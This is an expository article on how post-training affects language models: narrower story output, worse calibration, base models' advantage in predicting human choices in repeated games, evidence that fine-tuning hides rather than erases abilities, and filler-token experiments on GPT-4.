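The comparison includes no stories from base models, but the pretraining count is an indirect baseline. A model that reproduced the fiction in its pretraining data would hardly ever use the name Elias. The name was more common in the post-training data, but the four models used it about 46 times as often as it appeared there. Only 3.8% of the nearly 79,000 post-training stories included any of the 11 words, so the models cannot simply be copying the typical story in that data.

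The proportion was 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. This pattern is consistent with a weak KL penalty magnifying small differences in reward. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training stories, and towards the remaining harmless material. They did not test either explanation. The factor of 46 is approximate because it compares the output of four models with the training data of one.

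Asking models for something different increases variety only a little. In an experiment in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), several models took turns writing stories, and each prompt contained all the earlier stories and an instruction to make the new one as different from them as possible. Each model's stories became less alike, but an automated judge still found the models' stories much more similar to one another than to stories by people.

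### Calibration before and after post-training

A model is calibrated if the probability it gives an answer matches how often such answers are correct. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability should be correct. For multiple-choice questions, researchers can get these probabilities directly from the ones the model assigns to the tokens A, B, C and D.

The best-known result comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, the base version of GPT-4 was highly calibrated, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse. On multiple-choice questions from a set of exams, the two versions did equally well on average. Post-training therefore seems to have changed the model's confidence more than its knowledge. The result is more than three years old, and OpenAI did not make the base model available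 for others to check it.

Newer work usually summarises calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence, often ten bins that are each 10 percentage points wide, and compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of predictions, and $\text{acc}$ and $\text{conf}$ are the average accuracy and average confidence within the bin. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 with 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. The first bin has an accuracy of 75%, a gap of 15 points, and the second has no gap. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.09$.

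A model can have a low ECE even if its probabilities don't help identify the right answer. If it gave every option on four-option questions a probability of 25%, its ECE would be zero. Researchers therefore often also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct option and 0 for a wrong one. This score improves when a model is both calibrated and informative.

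Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured both on MMLU for six pairs of open-weight models. They tested each tuned model with and without its chat template, which separates the effects of training from those of the format.

| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned without template | ECE, tuned with template |
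|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Every tuned model was more accurate than its base model but worse calibrated. On average, tuning raised the ECE by about 13 percentage points, and the chat template added nearly 3 more. The GPT-4 result therefore extends to recent open models, and the template explains only a small part of the loss of calibration. Brier scores got worse in all six pairs, so the damage to the probabilities outweighed the gain in accuracy.

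Pretraining favors calibrated probabilities, while RLHF can make a model overconfident. Suppose a model cannot tell a group of questions apart, and A is the right answer to 70% of them and B to the rest. If the model gives A a probability of $p$, its average next-token loss is $-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$, which is lowest when $p$ is 0.7. If training instead rewards each right answer with 1 and each wrong one with 0, the average reward is $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is 1. A KL penalty keeps the best $p$ below 1, but it may still be close. If the reference model is perfectly calibrated and $\beta$ is 0.1, the formula for the optimum gives A a probability of about 99%, even though A is right only 70% of the time.

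Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, develop the first half of this calculation into a theory of why base models are calibrated. If a model were 70% confident in a group of answers but right about only 60% of them, a simple adjustment would reduce its loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would help. They assume that pretraining finds all of these easy improvements, and offer partial theoretical support for that assumption.

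The theory covers answers of any length. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning (such as "Paris" and "It's Paris"), and used the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia, factual questions and mathematics. Base models that answered directly were almost always well calibrated, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. Tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

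They also found that base models can become underconfident without any post-training when they write out a chain of thought before answering mathematics problems. The most common answer was nearly always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the samples than its accuracy warranted. According to the theory, a model needs to be able to predict its own distribution of answers before it starts writing to be calibrated, and on a hard problem it can't do so until it has finished reasoning. Comparing a base model that answers at once with a tuned model that reasons first would therefore mix the effect of tuning on calibration with the effect of reasoning.

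Researchers disagree about how much SFT harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one lineage and found the base model and its SFT version better calibrated than the version that also had DPO. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025), by contrast, reports that instruction tuning leads to overconfidence on MMLU regardless of the tuning dataset. The two findings are compatible because SFT's loss, which is the same kind used in pretraining, only encourages calibration on text like the SFT examples, and exam questions may be quite unlike them.

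Common benchmarks add to the problem by scoring "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A model with a 30% chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that training pipelines will keep degrading calibration as long as developers optimise for accuracy and don't measure calibration.

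### Predicting what people do

Social scientists increasingly use language models in place of human participants, and for that purpose a model's probabilities should match the choices people make. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares base and tuned models on a much larger scale than the experiments above. It covers 120 pairs of open-weight models from 23 families and measures how well they predict 10,050 decisions that people made in four kinds of repeated game.

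- In bargaining, two players take turns to propose how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round. The data contain 1,788 human decisions to accept or reject an offer.
- In persuasion, a seller who profits from every sale describes a product to a buyer over 20 rounds. The 3,180 human decisions are whether to buy.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchange price proposals, and either can walk away to deal with someone else. There are 1,182 human decisions.
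- The repeated matrix games are the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players choose at the same time and their joint choice sets the payoffs. They supply 3,900 decisions over ten-round matches.

For each decision, Shapira and colleagues gave the model the rules, the participant's role and the game's history. The prompt ended partway through a line of structured data, where the decision would come next. They took the model's probabilities for the possible decision tokens, such as "accept" and "reject", and rescaled them to sum to 1. The models wrote no text, so sampling settings could not affect the result. A model's score in each kind of game was the Pearson correlation between its probabilities and people's choices, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 means none.

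Each pair allowed up to four comparisons, one per kind of game. Shapira and colleagues dropped a comparison if either model gave less than 80% of its probability to valid decisions, or if both models had correlations below 0.3. That left 235 of 480 possible comparisons. The base model won 213 of them and the tuned model 22, a ratio of 9.7 to 1. The base models led by 75 to 4 in bargaining, 32 to 4 in persuasion, 25 to 1 in negotiation and 81 to 13 in the matrix games. They also won the majority under all the other thresholds the researchers tried.

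In those comparisons, each model received its usual format, plain text for base models and the chat template for tuned ones. To check whether the format was responsible, Shapira and colleagues repeated the comparison with identical prompts. Base models won by 5.0 to 1 when both models received plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the tuned model's chat template, which the base models had never been trained to use. The format thus accounts for some of the original margin, but most of the advantage comes from the models' parameters. Rewording the prompt also made little difference. Across ten versions of the bargaining and negotiation prompts, including some that asked the model to play a selfish or an emotional person, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons.

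The number of wins somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence. Models in the same family share much of their training, so the comparisons are not independent, and Qwen models alone account for 97 of the 235. Counting wins also ignores how large the gaps were. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the median gap in correlation was 0.43 in negotiation and 0.36 in bargaining, but only 0.11 in the matrix games. The human participants were also playing against language models, though nobody told them so for certain. These problems seem unlikely to reverse the result, since base models did better in each of the seven largest families and the gap grew with model size.

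Base models' advantage reversed in simpler settings. Shapira and colleagues tested 71 pairs of base and tuned models on 2,416 matrix games that people had played only once, with about 93,000 human decisions. The tuned model predicted those decisions better in 57 pairs and the base model in 14, and tuned models were ahead in all 12 types of game. On 1,001 choices between two lotteries, which involved no opponent, tuned models won by 62 to 28. Tuned models were also slightly better in the first round of the repeated games. In bargaining, they won the first round by 61 to 32 but lost by 82 to 4 from the second round onwards.

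Shapira and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing how people ought to choose from how they do choose. Labellers tend to reward fair, cooperative and sensible behaviour, so a tuned model's predictions shift towards what people approve of. In one-shot games, people's choices are often close to the textbook solution, the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Human choices in these games correlated at 0.62 with the equilibrium, and the tuned models' predictions were also closer to it than the base models' (0.41 against 0.28 on average). Over repeated rounds, people retaliate, bluff and build reputations, so approved behaviour predicts their choices poorly. Shapira and colleagues connect this to the narrowing that Kirk and colleagues had observed in RLHF models' outputs, and suggest that repeated games bring out the behaviour that RLHF makes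 improbable.

The explanation is plausible but not the only one. By the second round, the prompt contains a record of this player's earlier choices. Base models are trained entirely on continuing such records, so they may be better than chat models at picking up a player's habits from the text, even if both represent human nature in the same way. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from the use of history, the modelling of opponents or the novelty of long games.

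They also argue that the reversals rule out a general loss of ability, because a damaged model would do worse everywhere. That argument is sound, but their conclusion that the relevant knowledge survives goes further than the experiment supports. Neither plain text nor any of the reworded prompts brought the tuned models level with the base models in repeated games. The ability could be intact but hard to reach, or training could have weakened it while strengthening others.

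### The reply that narrow output is intended

A serious objection to much of this evidence is that an assistant should give its best answer every time, not sample from the things people might write. The argument came up in a forum discussion of text-davinci-002, an early tuned model from OpenAI. Suppose five users ask whether a claim is true, and the model assigns it a probability of 80%. A calibrated base model would answer "yes" to four of them and "no" to the fifth, while a good assistant would tell all five "probably". The assistant's output distribution is narrower, and every user is better off. People who use base models for factual questions often lower the temperature to get a similar effect.

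This is a good defence for questions with one right answer. All six tuned models in the comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues were more accurate than their base versions, and a user who reads only the chosen answer doesn't see the overconfident token probabilities behind it. The overconfidence is a problem for developers who rely on those probabilities, for instance to decide when to pass a question to a human expert.

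But the defence assumes that the assistant will say "probably" when it should. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this by presenting the four options one at a time and asking the model how confident it was that each was correct. When models stated a percentage, the ECE averaged 0.39 for base models and 0.61 for tuned models in their chat template. When they chose from a scale of phrases from "very low" to "very high", the averages were 0.34 and 0.50. These values are not comparable with the earlier table, because three of every four options were wrong, which heavily penalises a model that agrees with any suggestion. Still, the tuned models were worse than the base models at stating their confidence, the skill that the defence expects to replace calibrated sampling.

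The conversation format is part of the cause. The same tuned models stated percentages about 18 points higher, on average, when the template attributed an answer to them than when it attributed the same answer to the user. An assistant normally gives its own answers, so ordinary use produces the higher percentages.

The defence also doesn't apply when the user asks for randomness. The best response to a request for a random number is a fair draw, so a model that nearly always gives 7 is failing to follow the instruction. RLHF has trouble teaching this because the reward model scores one response at a time. A single 7 is a good answer, and its score doesn't reflect whether the model gave everyone else the same one. The hide-and-seek players lost because their choices weren't random enough either.

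Someone who wants one pleasant story may be well served by a lighthouse keeper called Elias, and annotators in the poetry contests did tend to rank the base model's poems low. But the lack of variety is a problem for people who want several drafts to choose from, and for readers as a group, who keep seeing the same characters and settings. Neither problem shows up when a labeller compares two responses to a single prompt.

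Base models also beat chat models, by 105 to 3, when one of Shapira and colleagues' reworded prompts asked the model outright to predict what a human would do. The standard prompts put the model in a participant's position, and one could argue that a good assistant should then make the wise decision, whatever a real person would have done. The reworded prompt avoids this objection because its best answer is the choice a person would probably make.

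## Why an ability can be hidden rather than erased

The repeated-game results leave open whether tuned models have lost some of what base models know about how people play or have just stopped using it. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) proposes that a language model infers which task a prompt poses and then performs that task, and that fine-tuning biases the inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. A tuned model could then fail at a task it can still do because it infers a different task from the prompt.

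### Inferring a task and performing it

The proposal builds on research into in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from worked examples in the prompt without any change to its parameters. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, use a prompt that gives the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability, although nothing in the prompt names the task. In their account, pretraining documents tend to stick to one kind of content, so a model that predicts them well has to infer what kind it is dealing with, and the same inference identifies the task in a prompt. In symbols, the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a sum over possible tasks $t$:

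$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_t p(y\mid t,x)\,p(t\mid x),\qquad p(t\mid x)\propto p(x\mid t)\,p(t)$$

The prior $p(t)$ is how common the task is in the training data, and $p(x\mid t)$ is how well the prompt fits it.

Fine-tuning could lower a model's score by changing either factor in the sum. If $p(y\mid t,x)$ gets worse, the model does the task badly even after identifying it, which is what the critics mean by erasure. If only the prior $p(t)$ shifts, the ability is intact, and a prompt that indicates the task more clearly will restore performance. Kotha and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly shifts the prior.

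### The regression experiment

To test this, they trained small transformers on linear regression, where the best possible prediction has a known formula. Each prompt lists some inputs $x_j$ with their outputs $y_j = w\cdot x_j + \text{noise}$ and ends with a new input, whose output the model must predict. The weight vector $w$ is the task. The experiment has four steps:

1. Draw a finite set of weight vectors and keep it fixed.
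2. Pretrain on a mixture of prompts. A share $\alpha$ of them use a vector from the fixed set, and the rest use a new vector drawn from a Gaussian distribution.
3. Fine-tune on prompts from the fixed set only.
4. Test the model on both kinds of prompt, before and after fine-tuning.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, give the best estimate of $w$ for each kind of prompt on its own. If the vector must come from the fixed set $w_1,\dots,w_M$, the estimate is an average of the set that favours the vectors with small errors on the examples:

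$$\hat w_{\text{fixed}}=\frac{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\,w_i}{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}},\qquad E_i=\sum_j (y_j-w_i\cdot x_j)^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. If the vector is new, the best estimate is ridge regression, $\hat w_{\text{new}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$, where $X$ and $y$ collect the example inputs and outputs. For the mixture, the best estimate combines the two,

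$$\hat w = g\,\hat w_{\text{fixed}}+(1-g)\,\hat w_{\text{new}},\qquad g=\frac{\alpha\,p_{\text{fixed}}(S)}{\alpha\,p_{\text{fixed}}(S)+(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{new}}(S)}$$

where $S$ stands for the examples and $g$ is the probability that they come from the fixed set.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 in pretraining, and a prompt's examples are 20 times as likely under a new vector as under the fixed set. Then $g$ is 1/21, or about 0.05. If ridge regression correctly predicts 3 for the new input and the fixed-set estimate is −1, the combined prediction is 2.81. Suppose fine-tuning then makes the model behave as if $\alpha$ were 0.99. The odds in favour of the fixed set become 99 to 20, $g$ rises to 0.83, and the prediction drops to −0.33. The model's answer is badly wrong, even though it can still do ridge regression as well as before.

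Kotha and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved performance on the fixed set and worsened it on new vectors, especially those closest to the fine-tuning distribution. The formula predicts this pattern because a shifted prior does most harm when the prompt is ambiguous. If the examples were 10,000 times as likely under a new vector as under the fixed set, $g$ would stay below 0.01 even with $\alpha$ at 0.99. If fine-tuning had instead damaged the parameters, there would be no obvious reason for nearby tasks to suffer most.

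There is some evidence that transformers compute such weights. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that when a transformer has memorised its training tasks, its internal states approximately encode the Bayesian probabilities of those tasks given the prompt. But models don't always behave like ideal Bayesians. Raventós and colleagues pretrained each transformer only on a fixed set of vectors and varied the size of the set. With small sets, the models followed the fixed-set formula and did badly on new vectors. Between about 16,000 and 33,000 vectors, they switched to something close to ridge regression, although the fixed-set formula was still optimal for their training data. A language model pretrained on trillions of tokens may likewise be able to do tasks it never stored, so the "prior over tasks" is best read as a summary of its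 behaviour.

### Conjugate prompting

If the prior has shifted, a user can compensate with a prompt that looks less like the fine-tuning data but requires the same ability. Kotha and colleagues call this conjugate prompting. The user transforms the prompt, runs the model on the result, and applies the reverse transformation to the answer.

In the regression problem, the transformation multiplies every example output by a constant. Ridge regression is linear in the outputs, so doubling them exactly doubles its prediction, and halving the result recovers the original prediction. But the vectors in the fixed set fit the doubled outputs much worse. Suppose this raises the evidence for a new vector in the earlier example from 20 to 1 to 2,000 to 1. Then $g$ falls from 0.83 to 0.05. If ridge regression predicts 6 and the fixed set still predicts −1, the model outputs 5.67, which halves to 2.83.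 In the actual experiment, this kind of scaling recovered some of the performance that fine-tuning had removed.

Kotha and colleagues used translation to test whether language models keep abilities that fine-tuning seems to remove, since fine-tuning data are mostly in English. They gave base and instruction-tuned models prompts in which the worked examples called for one task, but the final input looked like an instruction to do another. Base models usually continued the pattern of the examples, while tuned models were much more likely to follow the instruction. Translating the prompts generally reduced this gap, though not completely, and the effect varied with the language. The tuned models had therefore kept at least part of the in-context learning that they seemed to have lost in English.

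This is good evidence against complete erasure, but we can't infer much about RLHF in particular from it, since instruction tuning is a form of SFT. The behaviour in English also isn't clearly a defect, because someone who types an instruction after a few examples may well want the model to follow it, and developers tune models to do so. The experiment shows that tuning changed how the models resolved an ambiguity, which is narrower than a general loss of in-context learning.

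If a model fails a question translated into Hungarian, the cause may be weak Hungarian rather than a missing ability. A fair test therefore compares the base model's score with the tuned model's score within each language. In a related test, *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) kept the question in one language but told the model to answer in the language of its fine-tuning data. Accuracy often rose sharply, which means that the models could find the answer from the original question but could not express it in that question's language. Other researchers have taken chat models out of their usual format with filler tokens or chess records instead of translation.

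### Damage that stays in one prompt mode

In May 2026, a group of researchers posted an experiment to a forum that provides more recent evidence. They were studying the effects of fine-tuning one model, the student, on responses written by another, the teacher. The students included Qwen3 models with 4, 30 and 235 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The teachers ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The prompts for the main runs came from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday requests. Most runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

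The researchers then gave each student 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. Scores mostly held up on MMLU and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Some students did much worse on Math-500 and a set of olympiad problems, and Math-500 scores fell more on the harder problems. Removing the few simple mathematics problems from the training data made no difference. The researchers considered four explanations for the losses.

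One explanation for the loss in ability is that the student imitates a weaker teacher. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen models also got worse after training on responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger than they are. A line fitted to all the teacher-student pairs predicted a substantial loss even when teacher and student were equally able. Much of the correlation between the teacher's ability and the student's loss also came from the Llama models, and it dropped to 0.389 without them.

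The damage to the student was only weakly related to how improbable the teacher's text was to it. Lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher were even less probable to the student than the chat responses, but training on them did much less harm. This is evidence against another explanation of the damage, that the teacher's text is so improbable to the student that learning it moves the parameters erratically.

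A third possibility is that the training acts like random noise in the parameters, which should hurt a model whatever the prompt. To test this, the researchers put a tag for mode A or mode B in the system prompt of every training example. Half the examples had the mode A tag and the student's own responses, and half had the mode B tag and the teacher's responses. After training, the student did worse on the mathematics benchmarks in mode B but not in mode A. The same parameters produced both results, so the ability was still there.

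The researchers favour the remaining explanation, that the student adopts the teacher's style of reasoning and reasons badly in it. Qwen models, for example, normally format mathematics in LaTeX and markdown, but stopped after training on Llama's responses. Starting a response with a little text from the original student restored much of the performance. Two Qwen3 models that can reason before they answer lost less when the training covered only their final answers. Most convincingly, brief training on the student's own earlier responses to ordinary chat requests usually restored its scores. Those responses had nothing to do with the benchmarks, so they could hardly have taught olympiad mathematics from scratch.

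The two-mode result shows that damage can depend on the prompt, but not that it usually does. Training in mode A rehearsed the student's original behaviour, which may have protected it, and ordinary post-training has no such protected mode. The outcome also changed for one student, Llama 3.3 70B, when the researchers trained all of its parameters instead of using LoRA. It got worse in both modes and recovered only partly after the brief retraining, while the Qwen students still did well in mode A and recovered fully. The researchers suggest that Llama may have had trouble telling its own responses from those of its smaller relative, but they note that this wouldn't explain why the problem appeared only with full training.

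All the student models had already been through post-training, and the experiment added more SFT. It therefore compares chat models before and after further training, which supports the general claim that training can hide an ability more than any claim about what RLHF does to a base model.

### What hiding looks like inside a network

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, traced how fine-tuning hides facts. They taught a transformer facts about two groups of fictional people, such as their home towns. Group A's answers came from one half of the possible answers, and group B's from the other half. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of A's facts collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as the model learned them, and then slowly declined. A's facts never reappeared in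 training, so they must have survived the collapse.

The model gives every possible answer a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores to probabilities. Palit and colleagues split the change in these scores into a part shared by all of A's facts about the same attribute and a part specific to each fact. When they subtracted the shared part, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

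This shared shift has the same mathematical form as a change of prior. Adding a fixed amount to an answer's logit multiplies its odds against any other answer by a fixed factor, whichever person the question is about. Changing the prior in Bayes' rule while keeping the evidence the same has the same effect. In both Palit and colleagues' study of facts and Kotha and colleagues' study of tasks, fine-tuning made one group of outputs more likely across inputs and left much of the more specific knowledge in place.

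The collapse also occurred in OLMo 2 1B, a real pretrained model. Recall of the old facts came back during training when the new facts were random ones about invented people, but never when they were true facts about products. Even in the product case, where the model's answers alone would have suggested permanent loss, Palit and colleagues restored most of the old facts by removing a single direction from the change to each weight matrix. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

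In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) examined six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions. He trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal states as input, to tell whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. The probes separated the two kinds well, but the models' own answers did not, often ranking human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. On average, post-training made the answers less accurate, lowering $d'$ (a measure of discrimination that is zero at chance) by 0.34.

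Laubrock then asked whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, and post-training had the opposite effect. The probes were nearly perfect for every model, but several base models answered poorly, and post-training corrected their answers. Base models, too, can evidently fail to use information they have, and post-training can help them use it, as Lambert's elicitation theory would predict.

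A successful probe is weaker evidence of a hidden ability than a successful prompt. Classifiers that only counted words and word pairs also separated the German texts well, so the information was in the texts themselves. A probe can pick up such information whether or not the model has ever been able to use it.

### Tests that separate hidden from erased

If post-training has erased an ability, worked examples, repeated sampling and brief retraining should all fail to restore it. But each of them can also fail when the ability is only hidden.

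Worked examples are evidence of which task is intended, so they can outweigh a biased prior. If every example is three times as likely under the right task as under the wrong one, five examples are enough to overcome prior odds of 99 to 1 against the right task. Overcoming odds of a million to one would take 13. A model that fails with five examples may therefore still have the ability but be strongly biased toward the wrong task.

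In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) observed such failures in models trained to forget certain data. When this training caused a general collapse in performance, five worked examples from the forgotten data did not restore it, but brief fine-tuning did.

Repeated sampling can reveal a hidden ability when the right response has become rare. If that response has probability $p$, the chance that it appears at least once in $k$ samples is $1-(1-p)^k$. At a probability of 0.1%, a thousand samples give a 63% chance. The problems must be hard to solve by luck, because ten random guesses on a four-option question include the right answer 94% of the time. Pass@k comparisons of base and reasoning models rely on the same logic.

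In the May 2026 experiment, the Qwen3 30B student trained on Llama's responses did worse on olympiad problems than the original model. The gap narrowed as the number of samples rose to 64, but it did not close. Retraining on a student's own responses usually restored performance, so such a gap is poor evidence that the ability was erased.

Retraining is the most sensitive of the three tests, but it can also teach the missing ability again. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They pretrained a model on facts about 100,000 fictional people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of training on the new people, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then took copies of the model saved at different points in this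 last stage, retrained them on half of the original questions, and tested them on the other half. The retraining data did not contain the facts in the test, so a model that had lost those facts would have scored close to zero. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies saved during the first 150 steps and to 96% for the copy saved at the end.

### Evidence of lasting loss

The missing 4% in that experiment suggests that some loss lasts, and Palit and colleagues found similar slow erosion beneath the reversible collapse. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar separation in transformers pretrained on sequences from an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned on sequences that lacked some of its rules. Fine-tuning quickly suppressed the behaviour that depended on the missing rules, but the underlying ability deteriorated only after much longer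 training. Erasure may therefore depend more on how long post-training lasts and how narrow its data are than on how much the model's behaviour changes at first.

In a very simple model, narrow training can erase in-context learning completely. Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, analysed a one-layer attention model that pretraining had taught to solve regression problems from examples. They then worked out the best parameters for a single task, with weight vector $\theta_0$, when the prompt contains no examples. Applied to a prompt with $n$ examples, those parameters give the prediction

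$$\hat y=\frac{1}{n+1}\Big[\theta_0\cdot\Big(x+\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i\Big)+\frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\Big]$$

where $w$ is here any positive constant. With no examples, the prediction is $\theta_0\cdot x$, as intended. With examples, the new input $x$ still enters only through $\theta_0\cdot x$, so no choice of examples can make the model apply a different weight vector. The part of the parameters that compared the new input with the examples is now zero.

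This contradicts the task-inference account, in which the model can still solve other regression problems and only its prior changes. The two results differ because Lee and colleagues assume that training reaches its optimum in a model too small to keep a skill that training no longer rewards. A large language model has far more capacity, and post-training covers many tasks. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on humanities questions from MMLU, its accuracy rose when the prompt had no examples and fell when it had seven. That drop could mean that the ability to learn from examples was hidden or that it was erased.

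The clearest lasting losses in full-sized language models come from attempts to make them forget specific data. When Xu and colleagues used one such method on the 6-billion-parameter model Yi-6B, accuracy on the targeted data fell from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. One round of retraining on the same data brought it back to about 77%. But in some runs with many successive rounds of forgetting, performance collapsed on both the targeted data and everything else, and retraining could not restore it. Xu and colleagues also report one apparently permanent loss that left other abilities intact, a result they describe as exceptionally hard to achieve.

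Ordinary fine-tuning seems to do much less lasting damage. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) concludes that models from several families forgot almost nothing when developers fine-tuned them to reason in Greek. An apparent loss of common sense was an artefact of the answer format. General ability was unchanged in two families, but a third still scored 3.2 points lower in Greek after a repair to its format. The only loss the paper counts as genuine is that some versions kept to the required answer format less reliably.

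None of the experiments that found a lasting loss compared a model immediately before and after RLHF. They show that fine-tuning can erase abilities if it is long, narrow or destructive enough, but it is still unknown whether RLHF on a leading chat model ever meets those conditions.

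## Experiments that push a chat model out of its usual format

If post-training hides an ability by biasing a model towards assistant-like tasks, an input unlike anything in post-training might bring the ability back. People have tried this by adding meaningless text to a conversation, and by giving a model a chess game as a plain list of moves instead of a request. Most of these experiments are informal tests that individuals ran on closed models, often with small samples and usually without access to the base version.

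### Meaningless text before the answer

Language models usually solve more problems when they write a chain of thought before the answer. The written steps might help because of their content, or because each extra token allows more computation. A transformer passes every token through the same fixed number of layers, and the computation for later tokens can use the internal results from earlier ones. Filler text, such as the alphabet or a count to 20, therefore allows more computation without adding any readable reasoning.

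This extra computation runs in parallel, whereas each step in a chain of thought can build on the step before. For example, Euclid's method finds the greatest common divisor of 48 and 36 by dividing 48 by 36, which leaves 12, and then dividing 36 by 12, which leaves no remainder, so the answer is 12. The second division needs the remainder from the first. A model with plenty of filler could instead test many possible divisors at once.

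In 2023 Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether models benefit from filler. Each model saw three worked examples in the prompt, then wrote the filler itself, followed by the answer. GPT-4 did four mathematical tasks, while GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did some of them. For the older GPT-3 models, Sachan measured the probability of the correct answer on tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of problems that often need several steps.

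| Model | Task | Effect of filler |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GSM8K word problems | about 10 percentage points higher |
| GPT-4 | Addition | noisy, perhaps a weak gain |
| GPT-4 | Greatest common divisor | noisy, no clear trend |
| GPT-4 | Quadratic sequences | none |
| GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 | Some of the same tasks | none |
| GPT-3 models | BIG-Bench Hard | none |

The GSM8K gain was statistically significant and appeared again with a slightly different prompt. However, Sachan started with four kinds of filler and dropped two after poor early results, which makes it somewhat more likely that one of the others would succeed by luck. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 often got the filler wrong, for example by skipping a number while counting, so their results are a weaker test.

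Extra computation doesn't obviously explain this pattern. Finding a common divisor is the task best suited to parallel work, but it showed no clear gain. Word problems improved most, even though they usually have to be solved one step at a time.

### RLHF or routing?

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, thought filler should normally be useless or harmful, because fixed text gives no information about the task and can't record intermediate results. He therefore looked for something unusual about GPT-4.

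Gwern suggested that the filler took GPT-4 out of its RLHF distribution. Strings like "a b c d e" are probably very rare in RLHF data, so the model would have to fall back on what it learned in pretraining. If RLHF had made GPT-4 worse at word problems, this would restore some of the lost performance. Gwern conceded that RLHF might have destroyed the ability instead, but thought this unlikely because large models have spare capacity and OpenAI seemed to mix some ordinary training into RLHF to preserve knowledge. He also pointed to a calculus exam on which GPT-4 scored lower after RLHF. His proposal resembles the task-inference account of Kotha and colleagues.

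Gwern's other explanation was GPT-4's architecture rather than damage from RLHF. Many people believed at the time that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, a network in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. If the router was sending ordinary-looking problems to weaker experts, strange text might make it use stronger ones. This would explain why only GPT-4 improved, since Gwern believed that the other models had no such router. He added that both explanations could be true, since RLHF had damaged GPT-4's calibration and a poorly calibrated model might fail to distinguish hard problems from easy ones.

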